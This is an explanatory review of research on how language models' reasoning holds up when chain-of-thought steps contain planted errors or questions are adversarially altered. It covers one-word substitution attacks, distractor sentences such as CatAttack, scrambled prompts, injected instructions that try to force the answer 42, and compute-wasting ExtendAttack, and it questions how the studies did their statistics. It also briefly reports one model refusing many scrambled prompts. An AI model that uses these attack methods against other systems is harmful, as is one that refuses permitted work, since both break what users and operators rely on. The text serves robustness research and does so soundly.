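A changed question can make a model skip a step or miscalculate, and also get the final answer wrong. The bad step caused the wrong answer only if the model used that step to reach it. The written steps could instead only describe a calculation that happens elsewhere in the network, and something earlier would then have caused both the bad step and the wrong answer. Grading the steps can't show which of these happened.

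Researchers test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by planting an error in it. They alter one step of a partly written solution and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes to match, the model was relying on the altered text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used an early version of this test to detect post-hoc reasoning, in which a model settles on an answer and then writes steps to fit. When the altered steps led to a number that was not among the multiple-choice options, the model often chose the closest option, so the steps had some influence in those cases.

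### Faults in the worked examples

In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) instead put the faults in the worked examples that come before the question. One of their tasks was addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. To add 86 and 57, you add 6 and 7 to get 13, which is 9 + 4, so you write 4 and carry 1. Then 8 + 5 + 1 is 14, which is 9 + 5, so you write 5 and carry 1, and the answer is 154. The faulty examples also contained irrelevant sums such as 13 + 8 = 21, but the other steps didn't use them and the answer was still 154.

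GPT-3.5 solved 46.4% of new base-9 sums after three clean examples. When the examples included irrelevant facts, such as the names of the five oceans, it solved 32.1%. When they included the misplaced sums, it solved 13.1% on average and only 6.0% with the largest amount, slightly below its 7.2% with no examples. Gemini Pro solved 88.0% with clean examples, but its accuracy fell by 66.8 points with a medium amount of misplaced sums. Misplaced steps reduced accuracy less on other tasks. On questions about family relations, GPT-3.5 fell from 45.7% to 32.8%.

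GPT-3.5 still solved 34.5% of the base-9 sums when Zhou and colleagues shuffled the solutions, so that each example question came with the steps for another. The model seems to learn a procedure from the examples, including any useless sum that appears in all of them. The experiment therefore shows how readily a model imitates bad steps, but not whether its answer depends on its own steps, because it writes new steps for each question.

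### Three apples become seven

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Renee Jia and Di Mu planted errors in solutions that the model had written itself. In their example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the model correctly writes that the total is 5 + 3 = 8. The researchers change this step to say that she buys 7 more, for a total of 5 + 7 = 12. They delete everything after it and let the model continue. Three things can happen:

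- The model ignores the error. It concludes that she has 8 apples and never mentions the 7.
- The model corrects the error. It points out that the problem says 3, and works out 8 again.
- The model carries the error forward and answers 12.

Jia and Mu tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family on GSM8K, the exam questions of MMLU and the harder logic and language tasks of BBH. They kept only multi-step solutions that reached the right answer, then altered a step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On GSM8K they changed a number or swapped an operation. On MMLU and BBH they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. All figures in the table are percentages.

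| Model | Questions | Accuracy before any change | Ignored | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | BBH | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
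| DeepSeek-R1 7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | BBH | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama carried the planted errors forward more often on the sets that were harder for them. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends on its written steps when the question is hard but not when it is easy.

The DeepSeek model carried few errors forward, which the researchers attribute to its training in checking its own work. But they altered the steps that the model writes after its long private reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the context, the model could copy the answer it had already worked out there.

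The split between ignored and corrected errors is much less reliable than the count of wrong answers. A language model sorted the continuations, and the share of right answers it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. Under the main instructions, silently going back to the 3 counts as a correction, but in the apples example it counts as ignoring the error. Two people then labelled 500 continuations independently. They agreed every time on which errors had been carried forward, and they moved 86 of the 119 supposed corrections to "ignored".

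They also found that the scoring program had marked some correct answers on BBH as wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations from the three sets, they counted 24% of the BBH errors as carried forward, whereas the program had counted 44%. They counted 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the three sets stay in the same order but the gaps between them are smaller.

### Difficulty or the kind of error?

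The table compares altered numbers on an easy set with false statements on harder ones, so either the difficulty or the kind of error could explain the increase. Jia and Mu therefore tested Gemma on the missing combinations, false statements on easy problems and altered numbers on hard ones. For hard arithmetic they used a BBH task of long sums with no story. The figures are the percentages of planted errors that Gemma carried forward.

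| Questions | False statement | Altered number or operation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Multistep arithmetic from BBH | 18.6 | 64.5 |

In a regression on all the Gemma results, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. That is hard to reconcile with the bottom row, where the kind of error makes a difference of 46 points on a single task. The regression sorts questions into four levels of difficulty, and the top level contains only altered numbers. The false statements planted in the same sums must be in a lower level, so the regression counts most of the 46-point gap as an effect of difficulty.

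Comparing exam subjects gives better evidence, since the format and the kinds of false statement stay the same across them. Gemma carried forward 7.5% of the planted errors in high-school psychology, where it normally gets 93% of the questions right, and 52% in college mathematics, where it normally gets 36% right.

The kind of change partly explains the very low rate on GSM8K. Nearly four fifths of the changes were swapped operations, and Gemma carried forward 2.6% of those, compared with 8.6% of the altered numbers. If a swap changed only the sign, turning 5 + 3 = 8 into 5 − 3 = 8, the total was still correct, and a model that continued with 8 had no error to correct. But the rate for altered numbers is also low, and smaller alterations gave similar rates, 6.1% when the researchers added 1 and 5.9% when they doubled the number.

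### Five faults in thirteen models

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested a wider range of models, from Ministral 3B, with 3 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2. They gave each model the first part of a GSM8K solution, once unchanged and once with a fault, and asked it to finish. They used 100 problems for each of five types of fault. The unchanged version controls for any help the model gets from having a partial solution.

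| Fault | Example | Average loss (points) | Gain in robustness ratio for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arithmetic | 9 × 4 = 15 | 18.0 | 0.194 |
| Unit error | 8 × 30 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds when the question asks for hours | 8.6 | 0.065 |
| False claim | After the correct 3/4 × 4,000 = 3,000, a note that the problem's author thinks it is −8,528 | 2.8 | 0.026 |
| Skipped steps | The solution breaks off and continues "Therefore, the answer is:" | 2.2 | 0.031 |
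| Extra steps | Remarks on Rachel's year of birth and favourite number | 0.4 | 0.006 |

The robustness ratio in the last column is accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy without it. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for seven of the models.

| Model | False arithmetic | Unit error | False claim | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
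| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| Mistral Large | −8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

False arithmetic in a planted step does by far the most harm to small models, and its effect shrinks the most as models get larger. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives half away. The planted step gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27. When a planted step gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and continued with 33.

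The exact slopes in the first table depend on guesses, because the makers of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models don't publish the models' sizes. Aravindan and Kejriwal assumed 500 billion parameters for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2 trillion for GPT-5.2, and argue that imprecise sizes matter little on a logarithmic scale. But the range from 3 billion to 2 trillion spans less than three factors of ten, so a tenfold mistake would move a model more than a third of the way across it. The trend for false arithmetic holds without the guesses. The four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters lost between 29 and 58 points, and the four with over 100 billion lost between 3 and 8.

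The results for the other faults are harder to interpret. The unit errors leave the quantity correct, since 240 minutes is 14,400 seconds. The researchers warn that questions such as "How long will it take?" don't always specify a unit, so some of the recorded losses may be correct answers in another unit. Others are clearly mistakes, as when GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 to a question that asked for minutes.

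The skipped steps hardly hurt the larger models, but this doesn't show that those models can do without steps, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the missing ones before it answered. Ministral 3B answered immediately in a problem where two people's ages add up to 34 and one is 4 years older, and it gave the older person's age as 17 instead of 19. The printed version of this problem with extra steps already contains the 19, so the model only has to find it.

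A false claim can also reduce accuracy when the model doesn't adopt it. One problem starts with 30 squats yesterday and increases the number "by 5 more than the previous day". Ministral 8B first read this as 5 extra squats a day and reached 45 for the day after tomorrow. Given a note that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, it read the increase itself as growing by 5 each day and reached 60. The wording also allows that reading, so the note seems to have changed the model's interpretation of the problem.

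### Points lost and the robustness ratio

If a model has accuracy *a* with the clean steps and loses *d* points when they contain a fault, its robustness ratio is

(*a* − *d*) / *a* = 1 − *d* / *a*.

The ratio here is a model's accuracy with the false claims divided by its accuracy without them. The same loss in percentage points lowers this ratio more for a model that started with lower accuracy. With the false claims, Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 88% and Ministral 3B from 86% to 79%. Both lost 7 points, but their ratios are 0.926 and 0.919.

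The two measures can rank results differently. Llama 3.1 8B lost 17 points to false claims, falling from 90% to 73%, while Ministral 3B lost 15 points to skipped steps, falling from 78% to 63%. Llama lost more points but has the slightly higher ratio, 0.811 against 0.808, because it started from a higher accuracy. With 100 problems for each fault, the 0.003 gap is too small to be meaningful, so the example only illustrates how rankings can change. The loss in points measures the extra wrong answers a user would see. The ratio estimates how much of the model's ability remained, which makes it fairer for comparing models of unequal strength.

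Aravindan and Kejriwal also cap the ratio at 1, so Gemma's rise in accuracy from 95% to 97% with extra steps counts as 1.000, while chance losses of the same size count in full. Because of the cap, the average ratio for extra steps is 0.991, whereas dividing the average accuracies gives 0.996.

### Ignoring the steps or rereading the question

An answer of 12 apples is fairly clear evidence that the model used the altered step. A right answer is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu take the high rate of ignored errors on GSM8K to mean that Gemma reached its answers through internal shortcuts, without consulting the steps. But the question, with the original 3, was still in the context, and the model could have reread it. Making the model continue its solution prevents it from starting over in a new message, as they point out, but doesn't hide the question.

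Models seem to recover from planted errors partly by rereading earlier text. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) planted wrong numbers in correct solutions to problems from GSM8K and three similar sets, then read the continuations by hand. GPT-4 recovered most often when the planted number was a miscopy of one earlier in the text, less often when it was a wrong calculation result, and least often when that wrong result appeared twice. Silent recoveries, in which the model did not mention the error, depended less on whether the right number was available to copy than recoveries in which it did. Some silent recoveries may therefore come from a result that the model had already worked out internally.

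The difference between miscopied and miscalculated numbers may also explain Llama 3.1 8B's differing results. It carried forward only 12% of the errors that Jia and Mu planted in GSM8K solutions, yet it lost 35 points to the false arithmetic in *Fragile Thoughts*. A model can find the correct number of apples, 3, in the question, but it has to recalculate 42 + 14 to correct the 54. The comparison is rough because the two tests also used different problems, and their steps were written by different authors.

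A more precise experiment would block the model's attention to the question from the planted step onwards. If the model still answered 8 apples, it could not have done so by looking up the 3 in the question.

### The place of the error

Studies disagree on whether early or late errors do more harm. Across all three sets, Gemma carried forward 33.5% of the early errors and 22.5% of the late ones. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) likewise found early changes more harmful in nine reasoning models. The models usually recovered, but often wrote far longer solutions to do so. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K. Altering a number at the second step lowered accuracy by about 15%, and altering one at the last of four steps lowered it by about 52%.

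These results are compatible. The last step of a school problem usually produces the answer, so an error there makes the answer wrong, and the model has no later step in which to correct it. Jia and Mu placed no errors later than about three quarters of the way through.

### Planted errors and natural ones

An absurd error is easier to notice than a plausible one. Yee and colleagues raised numbers by either 1 or 101, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often from the larger change. All three also recovered more often when the researchers garbled ten characters in the text before the error, perhaps because garbled text makes further mistakes seem likely. Tests that plant steps such as 40 − 7 = 89 may therefore overstate how well models catch their own errors, which tend to be closer to the correct values.

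Unfamiliar text can also disrupt a model's reasoning apart from any error it contains. von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning written so far without changing its content, and accuracy fell. The rewording removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait", that seem to help reasoning models catch mistakes. When Jia and Mu inserted firm statements of a wrong answer into GSM8K solutions, Llama 3.1 8B treated nearly all of them as the end of the solution and wrote nothing more. Jia and Mu counted these cases as errors carried forward but left the results out of their main comparison.

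Jia and Mu planted errors only in solutions that had reached the right answer, as did *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). This makes sense, since a model can't recover a right answer it never reached. But it also means the model had just shown it could do each step where an error was planted. If a model itself miscalculates Maya's earnings as 24 × 7 = 158 dollars, it may well get 158 again when it checks, so models probably carry their own errors forward more often than planted ones.

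## Changes chosen to do the most damage, and models that reason at length

Testing a model on random typing errors measures how much accuracy it loses on average. An attack comes closer to measuring the worst case, because it tries many changes to a question and keeps one that makes the model fail. Gan and colleagues searched for damaging typing errors this way. Later attacks caused even larger drops in accuracy, but part of each drop may come from the number of tries rather than the changes themselves.

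### Replacing one word

*MSCR* (2025) describes an attack that changes a single word. For each word in a question, a program collects possible replacements from the nearest words in the attacked model's internal vocabulary, the synonym dictionary WordNet, and an older language model, BERT, which predicts words that could fill the gap. The program has the attacked model solve the question with each replacement in turn, stopping at the first wrong answer or when no replacements remain. A commercial model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, then confirms that the answer is wrong.

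The researchers attacked 12 open models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the models. The last column is the average answer length after the attack divided by the average before it.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, attacked | MATH500, original | MATH500, attacked | Answer length on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.1 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 75.0 | 1.91 |
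| Gemma 3 4B | 94.5 | 63.8 | 81.4 | 56.2 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 11.6 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.4 | 75.6 | 93.0 | 79.2 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.9 | 65.4 | 57.6 | 45.0 | 1.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 94.1 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 85.9 | 36.0 | 76.2 | 49.8 | 1.08 |

The DeepSeek model, a reasoning model, had the smallest loss on GSM8K, at 18.8 points. The researchers conclude that even large, strong models are highly vulnerable to a slight change in one word.

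It is hard to see how the edits could have caused some of the printed errors. One MATH500 question asks for the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. The edit changed the question's first word from "The" to "the". The DeepSeek model correctly found that the proper divisors of 284 add up to 220 and listed the proper divisors of 220, but then gave their sum as 220 instead of 284. The model may have made this mistake by chance while the program was trying that edit.

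### How many tries the attack gets

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on each of eight harmless rewordings of a question, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all eight right is

0.95<sup>8</sup> = 0.66.

If an attack tried all eight rewordings and counted the question as failed when any answer was wrong, measured accuracy would fall from 95% to 66%, even though no single rewording lowers accuracy.

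The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to fail on each question, which makes the effect as large as it can be. A model could also average 95% by always solving 90% of the questions and solving the other 10% half the time. It would then get all eight versions right on just over 90% of the questions, so the same attack would lower its measured accuracy by only about 5 points. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, so experimenters have to measure the effect. They do this by asking the unchanged question as many times as the attack uses edited ones, and counting the question as failed if any answer is wrong.

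*MSCR* reports no such comparison. Its original scores are averages of three runs with one answer per question, whereas a question counts as correct under attack only if the model answers every edited version correctly. The models ran with random sampling (temperature 0.6). If a question has 45 words and each has one usable replacement, the model must be right 45 times in a row. A model that got one answer in 200 wrong at random would do so on about 80% of questions, and Gemma 3 27B scored 77.8% under attack. Chance could therefore account for most of Gemma's loss, though nobody has measured how much it did.

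Longer answers may have a similar explanation. If a model tends to write more when it is going wrong, a search that stops at a wrong answer will tend to select long answers. The researchers suggest that weaker models' answers grew little because those models apply memorised templates instead of reasoning further when the wording changes. But the answers of Qwen 2.5 Math 7B grew by only 8% on GSM8K and by 44% on MATH500, so growth in answer length doesn't neatly separate models that reason from those that don't.

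The researchers also tested two other models on the edited questions they had found with Gemma 3 27B. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.4% to 81.5% on GSM8K and from 98.2% to 91.4% on MATH500. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 17.2 and 7.8 percentage points, respectively. This is a better test because the search had not selected for chance mistakes by o3 or GPT-4o.

However, the loss on GSM8K is surprisingly large. If the scores cover the whole test set, and only the questions that Gemma had failed contained a harmful edit, then o3 failed nearly four fifths of those questions. Edits that changed the correct answer would cause that many failures, but a synonym or a lowercase letter should not when the model otherwise solves 97% of the set.

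At least one printed edit did change the correct answer. In the original problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases its value "by 150%". The house is then worth $200,000, so he makes $70,000. The program changed "by" to "to". If the new value is 150% of the purchase price, it is $120,000 and Josh loses $10,000. If it is 150% of everything he spent, it is $195,000 and he makes $65,000. Gemma 3 27B considered both readings and answered $65,000, which counted as a successful attack. The check by Qwen3-Max-Preview should have caught this case, so it may have missed others.

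Other studies account better for the number of tries. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang asked both versions of each question 20 times and subtracted the differences due to chance. Gan and colleagues compared their chosen typing errors with random ones, which controls for the amount of damage to the text but not for the number of tries. Their search targeted refusals instead of wrong answers, though, so it was less likely to pick up random mistakes.

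### Sentences about cats

An attacker can also look for a sentence that causes wrong answers on any question. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) describe such a method, CatAttack, in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. Their target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, but searching with it would have been slow and expensive, so they used the cheaper DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning. GPT-4o added text to a question, V3 answered, and another model checked the answer against the key. GPT-4o could revise each question up to 20 times.

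V3 had solved 1,618 of 2,000 mathematics questions in their original form. For 574 of these (35%), the search found an edited version that V3 failed. R1 failed 114 of these 574 versions, and the researchers checked those failures by hand. Only 60% of the edited questions they checked still meant the same as the originals, and R1's answer was actually wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, or 3.4% of the 1,618 questions.

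The researchers took from these cases three sentences that don't depend on the question and added each one to 225 new problems. They ran each version six times and estimated the ordinary error rate from ten runs of the unchanged problems. The table shows how many times more often the two models answered wrongly when a sentence was added.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
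|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of your earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The last row is the source of the headline claim that the sentences triple the error rate. For R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is about ten problems out of 225 instead of three or four. But the row gives the attack three tries at each problem, and Rajeev and colleagues don't specify whether the baseline had three as well. If it had one, three tries at the unchanged problems would produce an error rate of up to

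1 − 0.985<sup>3</sup> = 4.4%.

The same calculation for the second model gives a rate of up to 8.2%, and the measured rate was 8.0%. The calculated rates are upper limits because they again assume that errors are spread evenly over the problems. Still, chance could explain nearly all of the threefold increase.

The rows for single sentences don't have this problem, because each compares one try with one try. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate to about 3%, or about 40 wrong answers out of 1,350. Because the researchers asked each problem six times, all 40 could have come from seven problems. According to the paper's summary, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of an error, but in the table it makes no difference to R1 and little to the other model.

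The printed examples also suggest that the three sentences work in different ways. Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers her costs in ten months, so her monthly revenue is $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. With the advice about saving added, the model answered $4,625, which would be correct if Kim saved 20% of her profit and used the rest to pay off the store, since 2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625. The advice is unrelated to most problems, but in a problem about money it reads like a condition. The audit of irrelevant clauses found the same difficulty in GSM-NoOp.

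In the example with the sentence about cats, the model had to find the chance of at least ten heads in twelve coin tosses when the first two are heads. The right answer is 56/1,024, or 7/128, but the model gave 7/32, which is 56/256. Nothing in the added sentence leads to that number, so the error looks like an ordinary slip.

The two answers in the example for the third sentence seem to be swapped. Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's, so Bob weighs 160 pounds. The paper lists 171.43 as the answer before the attack and 160 as the answer after it.

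Rajeev and colleagues also measured answer length. With an added sentence, 28% of R1's answers were more than one and a half times as long as its answer to the original problem, and 4.8% were more than four times as long. For OpenAI's o1, the shares were 26.4% and 1.3%. A reasoning model's answers to the same question vary in length anyway, and the paper gives no matching figures for repeated unchanged problems. The extra length is therefore weaker evidence of the added sentence's effect than the extra errors are. It is also unclear whether writing more helps a model solve the changed problem or is a sign that it is having difficulty.

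### A bound on how far a change can spread

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, approach this question mathematically. They treat reasoning as a calculation that repeats. After step *k* the model is in a state *h*<sub>*k*</sub>, which depends on the previous state and on the question *x*:

*h*<sub>*k*</sub> = *f*(*h*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *x*).

Both *h* and *x* are lists of numbers, and the first step starts from a state of zeros. An edit adds a small change δ to the question. The main assumption, called Lipschitz continuity, is that a step can't magnify differences without limit:

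change in *h*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ γ × (change in *h*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) + *C* × (size of δ).

The number γ measures how much of a disturbance one step passes to the next, and *C* measures how strongly each step reacts to the question itself. Wang and colleagues also assume that γ is below 1, so disturbances shrink as they pass along. Applying the inequality over and over gives their bound on the change in the state after *K* steps:

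change in *h*<sub>*K*</sub> ≤ [ *A*γ<sup>*K*</sup> + *C*(1 − γ<sup>*K*</sup>) / (1 − γ) ] × (size of δ).

Here *A* is the largest change that an edit causes in the first state, relative to the size of the edit. The first term in the brackets is what remains of that initial change. Each step multiplies it by γ, so it shrinks, which is why Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps make reasoning more robust. The second term comes from rereading the altered question at every step. These contributions approach a total of *C* / (1 − γ), so the bound never reaches zero, however long the model reasons.

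The conclusion about more steps doesn't follow from the bound. The first step starts from the same zeros whether or not the question has been edited, so by the paper's own assumption the edit can change the first state by at most *C* times the edit's size. If γ = 0.5 and *C* = 1, the limit is 2 and *A* can't be more than 1. With *A* = 1, the bracket rises with every step, from 1.5 after one step to 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three. More steps would help if *A* were 4, because the bracket would then fall from 3 to 2.5 to 2.25.

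The other conclusion also has a gap. The bound is an upper limit on the effect, and a limit above zero doesn't prove that any effect remains, only that the theory can't guarantee complete recovery. An example in the paper supports the conclusion better than the formula does. If an edit turns an arithmetic problem into a programming problem, no amount of reasoning will recover the original answer.

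The assumption also may not fit a model that writes its steps in words very well. The model has to choose a definite token before the next step. A tiny change in its internal state can change that choice from 8 to 9, and the next step then starts from a different number.

Wang and colleagues tested their conclusions on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They kept the questions the same and varied the accompanying instructions, using prompts collected from three programs that search for better wording. For each question they measured how much the answers disagreed, on a scale where 0 means every prompt led to the same answer. On competition mathematics, disagreement was 0.366 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.158 for a version of it trained on DeepSeek R1's long solutions, and 0.097 for Qwen 3 8B in its thinking mode.

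This fits the idea that long reasoning makes a model's answers more consistent, but the more consistent models were also more accurate. The retrained Llama solved 64.8% of the problems and the ordinary one solved 45.8%. A model that is usually right will usually give matching answers, since there is only one right answer, so the lower disagreement could come from greater general ability.

A second experiment comes closer to a real test of length. The researchers told the models to reason in exactly *K* steps, with *K* from 1 to 16, and then counted the steps the models actually wrote. Disagreement fell as the number of steps grew and then levelled off. That matches both of their conclusions about what happens, though the bound doesn't explain it. However, the experiment varied the instructions and left the question unchanged.

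### Scrambled questions and hidden instructions

Golikov and colleagues made much more drastic changes in their Robust Reasoning Benchmark of 2026. They scrambled the text of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways that a program can reverse exactly. One version puts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, so that a prime becomes a "not not prime". Others reverse the letters of every word, write the text back and forth across a grid, or alternate the words of two problems. The prompt includes the rule in plain English and an instruction to decode the problem before solving it. The answers never change, and a person could decode the text with pencil and paper.

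All eight models in the test reason at length, but the changes affected them very differently. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts, which lowered its accuracy but isn't a mistake in reasoning. The five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average over the 13 changes and up to 100% on single ones. Long reasoning alone was therefore not enough to prevent large losses, although the benchmark can't show how the same models would have done with less of it.

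Some of the open models' failures may be unfinished answers. Golikov and colleagues capped each answer at 32,000 tokens and counted any that reached the cap as wrong. Decoding the question uses some of those tokens before the model starts on the mathematics.

In another test, without scrambling, they gave the models several unrelated problems in one prompt, to be solved in order, and scored only the last. The open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the stronger commercial models were less affected. The researchers attribute this to the models' earlier reasoning, which stays in the text and draws attention away from the current problem. Some answers in this test also hit a length limit, this time 128,000 tokens. If the researchers are right, a long chain of thought can itself become a distraction, which Wang and colleagues' model doesn't account for.

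Letting a model reason for longer did seem to help against a different kind of attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI study, used both very easy problems, such as 74 + 98, and competition problems. Each prompt had a marked section that the model was told to ignore, where the attacker could write anything. One aim was to make the model answer 42 whatever the problem. With some exceptions, the attacks succeeded less often when the models used more computation to answer.

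Typing errors gave the opposite result. In the 2026 study *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, mistyped keys lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points with thinking switched on and by 9.3 points with it off. This difference of 5.4 points could be due to chance unless the sample was fairly large. With 100 questions, the number the study used for GPT-4o, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points, even if every changed answer had gone from right to wrong. With 300 questions, it would be about 5 points.

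A higher starting score probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two losses would be equal in proportion only if thinking had raised accuracy on clean questions by more than half, for example from 60% to 95%. Still, thinking may not have made GPT-5.4 more vulnerable to these errors. It is safer to conclude only that thinking gave the model no large protection against them.

### What more reasoning can recover

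These results are compatible because the changes differ in how much of the original information they leave in the question. If someone writes Maya's problem backwards and explains how, no information is lost, so a model that reasons long enough to reverse the text can solve the original problem. If a typing error changes one of her prices, the model can't recover the original price, however long it reasons. It can often, but not always, work out a misspelt word from the context.

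GPT-5.4 coped with scrambled competition problems when it had the rule for unscrambling them, but it lost accuracy when questions contained typing errors, which come with no such rule. The settings and questions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests another recoverable change. It replaced some of the characters in a question with code numbers written in various bases and added a note on how to read them. The aim was to waste computing time while keeping the answer correct. o3 reasoned for longer to decode the questions but solved almost as many. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its average answer grew from 7,407 to 11,041 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.3%, a difference of one problem. On AIME 2025, its answers were about a fifth longer and it solved two fewer problems.

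A problem's difficulty matters because the model has to decode and solve it within the same token limit. In the same tests, two open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters used between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens on average for an unaltered AIME problem. That is up to half the limit Golikov and colleagues set, and some problems take far more. A sum like 74 + 98 needs almost no work, so nearly all the extra computation in the OpenAI tests could go into dealing with the attack.

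The kind of change also affects what the model has to decide. In the OpenAI tests, the prompt identified the text to ignore, so a model could check its instructions. CatAttack doesn't label the sentences it adds, so the model has to decide whether they matter. Thinking for longer about why a problem mentions saving 20% may make a model more confident that Kim is supposed to save that amount.

Most of these figures describe older models. The attacks with replaced words and added sentences date from 2025 and used no model newer than o3, and the newest models in the other tests came out in the first half of 2026. Newer models may make fewer random mistakes, which would reduce their accuracy loss under repeated attack even if they handled changed questions no better. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to give each model as many tries at the unchanged question as at the changed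 versions.
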